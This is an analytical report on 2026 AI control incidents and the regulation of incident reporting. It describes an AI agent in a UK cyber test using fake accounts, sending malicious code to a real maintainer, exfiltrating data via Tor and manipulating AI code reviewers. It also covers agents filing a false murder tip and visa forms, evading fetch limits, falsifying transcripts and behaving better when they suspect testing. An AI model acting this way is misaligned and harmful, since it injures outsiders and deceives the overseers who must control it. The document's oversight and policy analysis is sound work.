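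People outside the institute prevented the damage. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused the change. The institute's security team noticed on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The worst run may have ended for a different reason, though. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), from the news site XenoSpectrum, reports that the agent kept attacking until it used up its token limit.

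The institute found no real-world harm, but conceded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone, but this limit was implied, so the episode counts as a control incident under the US federal definition.

### Notification and repairs

Before publishing, the institute told GitHub what the agents had done. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties. Its August statement gives no dates for these steps and mentions no report to the police or a regulator.

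The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to tighten control of internet access, add monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and review how it designs its tests. By early August it had also scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made the three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, and could resume most testing. The pause overlapped with September's dispute over early access, when the institute was already arguing from a weak position.

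### Who should have investigated

The institute had an obvious incentive to blame the model, and Anthropic to blame the test. Anthropic's first comment leaned towards blaming the test, calling for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. But Anthropic also accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports.

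The institute also acknowledged that its instructions in some runs had prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. The flaw is only a partial explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to revisit its view of internet access as models improved, and that it had no system for monitoring the test in real time.

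Outside experts disagreed about how bad this was. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety lab Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought it needed purpose-built monitoring. An independent investigator would want to know who at the institute approved the test without it and whether anyone objected. The institute's published explanations describe what went wrong with the set-up in some detail, but not how the institute came to approve the test.

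The longest published analysis does not cover this either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, six of the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examined only how alignment failures contributed to the incident, meaning failures of the model to act as its developer and operator intended. That is a reasonable subject for a research paper, but it means that the institute, like OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, chose a scope that excluded its own management.

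There were other candidates. The NCSC had the expertise, but it was helping to rebuild the institute's security and would have been reviewing work it was part of. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have similar institutes, though often set up with British help. A foreign institute would probably have needed Anthropic's consent to read the reasoning of a model that only approved partners could use.

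The institute chose METR, the evaluator that had looked into the Hugging Face breach. In its August statement, it was still working out the scope of the review with METR. On 23 October, more than eleven weeks later, Järviniemi and colleagues were still describing the handover of transcripts in the present tense. The government institute took longer to give METR access than OpenAI, a private company that had agreed terms with METR eight days after disclosing its breach. The transcripts hold information about real people unconnected to the test, which may account for some of the delay, and METR was busy at OpenAI until late August.

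The institute was the right body to act first because it had the records and could shut the runs down within an hour, which no outsider could have done. But it would have done better to hand the investigation of its own decisions before the test to somebody else in the first week.

### Who could see what

The institute had run the models on its own systems, so it held the transcripts and Anthropic needed permission to read them, a reversal of the usual positions.

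The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see versions without sensitive information. Järviniemi and colleagues mention no such arrangement with OpenAI, whose model took only two of the actions. The institute had promised in August to keep working with both companies.

Anthropic used its access to do its own study. It had left the British case out of its September assessment of other cybersecurity incidents and promised to review those transcripts later. On 23 October, the same day the institute's paper came out, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The study found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, matching the institute's count. Its review of the eight less serious runs added some detail, including repeated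 password guessing in six and attempts to manipulate AI code reviewers in five.

The institute also had unusually good access to the models. For its follow-up experiments, it could run them with the hacking filters off and read their full reasoning instead of a summary. Its paper quotes that reasoning directly, with marked redactions that mostly hide the maintainer's identity and details of the test network. METR had much less freedom to quote OpenAI's agents.

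Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect because the institute lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

The published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover any of this, including who would have paid if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had harmed the project's users. The unpublished testing agreements may cover some of these points, but the maintainer, who had more at stake than most, is not a party to any of them.

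It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have objected to the August statement, which named both companies and their models one week after the alert. The two organisations shared and discussed their findings, then each published its own report in October. They disagreed in print, which is the best evidence that neither had a veto.

### Why the newer models behaved better

The institute wanted to know why Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger. During the test, the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore went back to the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks regularly condense their history into a summary to save space. The researchers added evidence to the model's summary that the maintainer was a real person, then either let the model continue in a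 simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human developers commonly use such files. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

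They then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
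| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The institute ran these challenges with its own version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had released. Opus 5 simulated the world and classified the models' behaviour, including its own. There is no sign that this favoured Anthropic, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 came out worst. But when one Anthropic model grades another in an inquiry, it would be worth repeating the exercise with a different grader.

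Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better, but they disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute is not confident of that, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so the newer models' suspicion could partly explain their better behaviour.

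A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may instead attack more freely, because it expects nobody to be hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

Anthropic's own results give some support to the institute's caution. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's simulations Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The tests differ, so the 30% is not directly comparable with the institute's 0.3%, but the size of the gap suggests that a model's behaviour depends a lot on the scenario. The newest models also seem more alert to tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus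 5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

Both explanations could be right at once. One way to separate them would be to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, by altering its internal workings, and see whether the attacks return. Anthropic is better placed to try this because it already uses tools that read such states inside its models. It also knows what it changed in training between Mythos 5 and its successors. Both organisations can see what Mythos 5 did from the shared transcripts, but Anthropic still has most of the evidence about why the successors behave differently.

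## Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures and the US federal response

On Friday 9 October, two weeks before Anthropic and the UK institute published their studies of Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the incidents involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies, and the White House responded the same day.

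### The false tip and the visa forms

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models it sells to businesses and developers, make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that one page, on the Philadelphia police department's site for unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

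Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or making destructive submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip ended up in a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*), and the police did not pass it on for investigation.

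Axios made the visa applications public in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A State Department official told Axios that an Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said that nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. If that is right, a broken test came before the misbehaviour, as it had at OpenAI and at the UK institute.

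Anthropic also reported that Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their tool for fetching web pages. It judged the real-world impact of all this to be minimal, and the behaviour significantly less severe than the intrusions it had reported in July and September. That is a fair description of what happened, but an invented witness in a murder case could have done real harm if the police department's spam filter had not prevented it.

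The better reading of the federal definition is that the false tip counts as a control incident, though this is open to argument. Implied limits count, and any operator implicitly forbids its agent to invent testimony. NIST, NSA and CISA also give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident. However, Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on whatever page it found, and filling in a form is an obvious task to choose. A company that preferred not to report could therefore argue that the model had only followed its instructions, and under a voluntary system nobody could overrule it.

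### When the clock starts

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who said they were notified on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told the affected party |
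|---|---|---|---|
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| 19 further visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |

If an agreement had required Anthropic to give notice "within 24 hours", counting from the event would have put the deadline for the tip on 19 July, when nobody at the company knew there was anything to report. Counting from discovery would have put it on 29 September, and Anthropic would have missed it by eight days. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends the second rule for national security, with the provider notifying a government agency at most 24 hours after discovering an incident.

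Discovery is the more sensible starting point, but it isn't always a single moment. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the company didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July. A lawyer could defend either date as the date of discovery.

An agreement that starts the clock when a company "becomes aware" of an incident would also have to settle whether a flag from one Claude model about another counts as awareness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found nothing else as severe as the four intrusions Anthropic already knew about. It included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, so it may have covered the transcripts of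 the murder tip and the first visa application. If it did, either the scan missed them or a model read them and rated them less serious, weeks before Anthropic's recorded discovery date.

A notice deadline that runs from discovery also favours companies that monitor less. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the January intrusion. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and only then did the company launch the much larger scan. Without an outside request for evidence, the incident might have gone unreported for much longer. A notice term therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, because otherwise a company could meet its deadline by not reading its logs.

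Anthropic could have protected the murder inquiry without a finished analysis by sending the police a two-line message on 29 September, telling them which tip to ignore and that details would follow. It had a reasonable case for taking some time after discovery, because it had to work out which sites were real, who ran them and whether there were more cases, and it had several agencies to contact.

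Anthropic told the police on Wednesday, the State Department on Thursday, and the White House task force and the public on Friday. A company required to give "immediate notice" could meet that duty on any of the three days, depending on who was owed the notice.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs after 72 days and the January intrusion after about seven months, so it evidently keeps test transcripts for months. In 2025, it kept customers' conversations for 30 days by default. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and no filter had flagged the conversation, Anthropic might have deleted the transcript before looking for it.

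### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, the day after Anthropic found the tip, developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration has since called it a memorandum of understanding. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its co-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

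Anthropic contacted the task force on 9 October. In a statement to Axios the same day, the task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models "immediately", repair any harm and put safeguards in place against a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote. They called it a critical national security obligation and warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

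The wording is firm, but the basis for making the process compulsory is unclear. The task force cited no statute, only the memorandum, which a court would probably not enforce. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not make clear how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. Ferguson's commission has its own compulsory powers (see section 8), but the statement did not invoke them.

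The task force did not define an incident, so it is unclear whether near misses or escapes that harm nobody count. It also did not specify how many hours "immediately" meant, name an office to receive reports, or say whether Anthropic's wait from late September to 9 October was the kind of delay it would not tolerate.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop five months earlier, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that they all learn from one another's mistakes. Incident reporting is a formal notification of a qualifying event to a designated government body. Nobody can report properly until it is settled which events qualify and which body receives the reports, and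 the task force settled neither in its statement. It announced something closer to an expectation that companies would speak up.

The task force expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement after reporting an incident, and told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and any Americans harmed. The remediation demand goes further than the published British and American agreements, none of which covers who pays for damage. But the task force claimed no right to see logs, run the model or interview engineers, and did not ask companies to preserve evidence. It also gave no role to the US institute, the government body with staff who could read a transcript and judge the company's explanation.

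The emphasis on law enforcement could also make companies less forthcoming. Anthropic described its models' behaviour as "unintended", while the task force described it as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, and whether Anthropic's staff intended to deceive is a separate question from whether the model did. A general counsel who reads the task force's statement will want to know whether the company's next report could end up with a prosecutor, and will probably want some days to review that report before it goes out.

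The administration had a decent reason to demand notice. Agents had filed false papers with one of its own departments, and a reminder about voluntary commitments would have looked weak. Demanding notice first and working out the procedure later is normal after a scandal. But the demand came with terms that give companies reasons to be careful about what they write down.

How much to publish is also unresolved, because the task force and the affected organisations wanted different things. The task force expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Anthropic had withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. The police and the State Department then identified themselves, so readers learned more about both cases from the victims than from the company.

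### What the ten practices ask of developers

One week after the task force's statement, the US institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) identifies unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards as the main concern.

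Much of the advice on preparation reads like a response to the summer's incidents. The agencies want developers to limit an agent's access to what its task requires, discard infrastructure after one use, and keep agents from communicating outside intended channels, as OpenAI's agents did to organise their attack. They also want instructions that clearly state the limits of the task and, "where possible", a strict list of permitted network destinations, with a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. A strict list would have kept Haiku off the police site, but it would also have ruled out a test on random web pages. Blocking form submissions at the gateway would have been a workable compromise.

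Several of these preparations would help an investigator later. The agencies ask developers to write a control policy that sets out intended responses to defined scenarios. An investigator could compare that policy with what staff did, which would have been useful at OpenAI, where on-call staff let a run continue after an alert. The agencies also say developers should set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. However, they list severity scoring as an area for future work, so for now each company would score its own incidents on its own scale. They also recommend drills that include reporting. A developer could invite the US institute to take part in one, which would be an easy way to learn who would contact whom during an incident.

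The preparation advice also includes a recommendation that developers "partner with independent external auditors and evaluators" before anything goes wrong. The UK institute's slow handover to METR showed that this is the right time to do it. But the developer picks the partner, and either side can end the partnership. The government gains no right to appoint an evaluator or see its findings.

Under the fifth practice, the organisation should collect, retain and analyse evidence. The company that had the incident therefore holds the evidence about it. This is unavoidable in the first hours, but it becomes a problem if the company's analysis is the only one, as it was for OpenAI's missed warnings. The practice also doesn't fully cover cases where two organisations each hold part of the record. All four intrusions in Anthropic's September assessment happened in tests that one evaluation partner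 had built. The partner's set-up was wrongly connected to the open internet, while Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The partner's configuration records would matter as much as Anthropic's transcripts, and both organisations are in the agencies' intended audience.

The eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties. Anthropic did this in Philadelphia, where its representatives met police officials, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026). The agencies also recommend that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which Hugging Face could have used in July. Such a channel would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because the model wrote as a human witness and they had no reason to connect the tip to Anthropic. When affected parties don't know whose agent they dealt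 with, the developer has to contact them first.

The guidance's ninth practice is to notify government, which the agencies recommend as a voluntary step but the task force had called compulsory a week earlier. A developer's lawyer would have trouble saying which describes the company's actual duty. The stronger objection is that voluntary guidance can't give the government any power over a company. An agency that receives a report may offer help, ask questions or refer the matter to the FBI, but the company may decline to answer unless some other law obliges it to.

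*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* goes much further. After the 24-hour notice, a government agency would have the authority to obtain enough information to investigate and to demand better security from all relevant AI providers. The second power would let the government respond to one company's accident by requiring changes at its competitors too, which seems sensible when both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real systems from faulty tests within the same year. The scheme has a narrower trigger, though. Providers would write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deployment and report any event that weakens a claim in it. A false murder tip would probably not qualify unless the developer had claimed that its agents stay within their instructions.

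The tenth practice is to share information publicly. Anthropic's October report is a fair example of what a company will publish when it sets the terms itself. Anthropic published it two days after telling the police. The report explained the behaviour category by category, but outsiders could not check most of the cases.

Companies may disagree with the government about which events the practices cover. The guidance includes incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation, but in its press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disables its own monitoring inside a laboratory and is caught at once would be an incident under the guidance, but arguably not under the press release. Investigators would most like to hear about such events because they happen before any damage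 is done. The NSA also urged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, a far wider group than those that train or evaluate agents.

### Auditors before standards

The accord's deadlines were set on 3 December. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

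On that schedule, the auditors will start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. The delay is short, and they could spend it learning the companies' systems. A more lasting oddity is that the list of companies doesn't match the US institute's announced testing agreements. Microsoft has had an agreement since May but is not among the six companies, while Meta and Nvidia are on the list without an announced agreement. After a failure, the government could have a testing relationship, audited controls, or both, depending on the developer.

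An auditor who has approved a company's controls would also be a poor choice to investigate their failure soon afterward, for the same reason that the National Cyber Security Centre was badly placed to review the UK institute's security. The company would be paying the auditor for both opinions. Auditors could still be useful on the first day, because they would already have confidentiality terms and some knowledge of where the logs are. A company could ask its auditor to take a sealed copy of the evidence before the parties agree on who should examine it.

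## What existing law can compel from a developer

A developer can legally refuse to help either institute with an investigation. Some other public bodies have more power. The European Union's AI Act and a California law known as SB 53 already require the largest developers to report certain failures, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also used its general consumer protection powers to demand documents and testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of the three laws and the FTC's powers, because it was serious and well documented but injured nobody.

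### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists the harms that make an incident serious: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property.

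"Undue delay" is vague, so the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, sets deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Google and OpenAI agreed to the code in 2025, and Meta refused (ITPro, *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*).

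| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

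A hack has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because an intruder can keep doing damage while the company investigates.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report. This settles some of the argument about discovery that followed the false murder tip in Philadelphia. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files on 20 July, so on that reading its first report was due by 25 July. The alert of 27 June would not have started the reporting period, because the agents had not yet attacked anyone outside OpenAI.

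The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must contain a root cause analysis, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. For the Hugging Face incident, the analysis should cover the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June, which METR's researchers had agreed not to examine. But OpenAI would write the analysis itself, and the code does not require anyone to publish it.

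Signatories must also keep documentation of the information they gather about an incident for at least five years. But the incident rules do not require them to keep every log, or a copy of the model that an outsider could run.

Companies need to report near misses only in the final report on a serious incident, as part of any pattern connected to that incident. An agent's escape from a test would not require a report by itself if the agent did nothing harmful.

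### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models, and model recalls among the possible measures. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The most useful power for an investigator is in Article 92 of the Act, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. Under Article 92(1), the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. It can then evaluate the model only if the information the company supplied was not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can request access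 through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or by other technical means, including source code. A 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the work, and Article 68 requires them to be independent of any provider of AI models. Of these laws, this provision comes closest to providing for an outside investigator whom the developer does not choose. Experts who meet the independence requirement might be hard to find. METR, for example, accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its inquiry, and the Commission would have to decide whether an evaluator in that position is independent enough.

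Article 92 gives experts access to the model and its code but not to the engineers. An expert could measure how often a model ignores its limits but would have to ask the company in writing who approved a test.

### Did EU law cover the breach?

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It is less clear whether the AI Act required this, because copying private code and some internal data is hard to describe as serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that the guidelines are not binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI chose to sign, also counts them, so OpenAI had a clearer duty to notify under the code than under the Act.

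The dates could also help OpenAI. The rules for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A court might have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for something it did in July.

The bigger dispute is over the Act's exemption for research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October lawyers contested the Act's reach on that basis. The exemption would fit OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to release, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well because Sol was already on sale. People familiar with the Commission's inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't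 apply at the stage where most of 2026's known control incidents happened.

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. This falls short of Fischer and Presta's account, in which the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the requests went out in October and asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

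### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
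3. The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the list by limiting some categories to events that caused actual harm, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

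A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law does not let the office demand logs, run the model or question staff.

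Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office or the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, so a report could reach the US institute. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients. From 2027 the public will get an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first three categories do not fit, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is closer, because the falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reported sixteen days after the hearing look like deception aimed at the developer. The exclusion for tests might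 not apply, because OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would falsify their records.

The breach would still have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths, and a claim would probably fail on that requirement. Snow's conclusion was therefore reasonable, but he reached it before the best evidence on the fourth category was public. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

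Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Few people outside the companies could tell, because the reports are confidential and the reporting threshold is so high that a compliant developer would normally have nothing to report.

The law's other provisions may have more force. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Breaking the framework or failing to report can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach and could examine whether OpenAI's response to the May and June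 alerts followed its published rules.

SB 53 also bars a developer from punishing employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An OpenAI engineer in such a job could take that kind of concern to the US institute. The protection does not cover telling METR or the UK institute, and lawmakers removed contractors from it. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI was about communication with METR, so this protection would probably be little help in a similar case.

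### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so the Hugging Face breach would very probably have fallen below New York's threshold too. An earlier version might have covered it. A spokesman for the state senator who wrote the bill told San Francisco Public Press that incidents under that version "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm" (*California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*). Fischer and Presta write that Illinois has passed a similar law, also effective at the start of 2027, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the shared definition.

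New York's reporting deadline improves on California's. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. It therefore cannot gain time by delaying its determination. The deadline for imminent danger to life is 24 hours, as in California.

The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but the office may share them with other government bodies. Large developers must name three people to answer the office's inquiries, so an investigator would know whom to call. They must also pay a share of its running costs, so a company could not cut the office's budget by withdrawing its cooperation.

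The office can also write rules that require "post-critical safety incident information", which could include a proper account of causes, but only for events that meet the definition. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that no standards exist yet for incident reports or the analysis that follows, and that the Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original amounts were ten times higher and that New York left out California's whistleblower protections.

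### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped. Criminal law is also of limited use. Fischer and Presta point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted without instructions.

The FTC can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive business practices, and it began looking at AI developers in the summer of 2026. Walker (2026) made the investigation public on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October, five days after the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible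 lawsuit. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News reported the agency's confirmation in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Axios's source said the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This mix suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The demands could produce the internal messages about missed warnings that no other inquiry has obtained.

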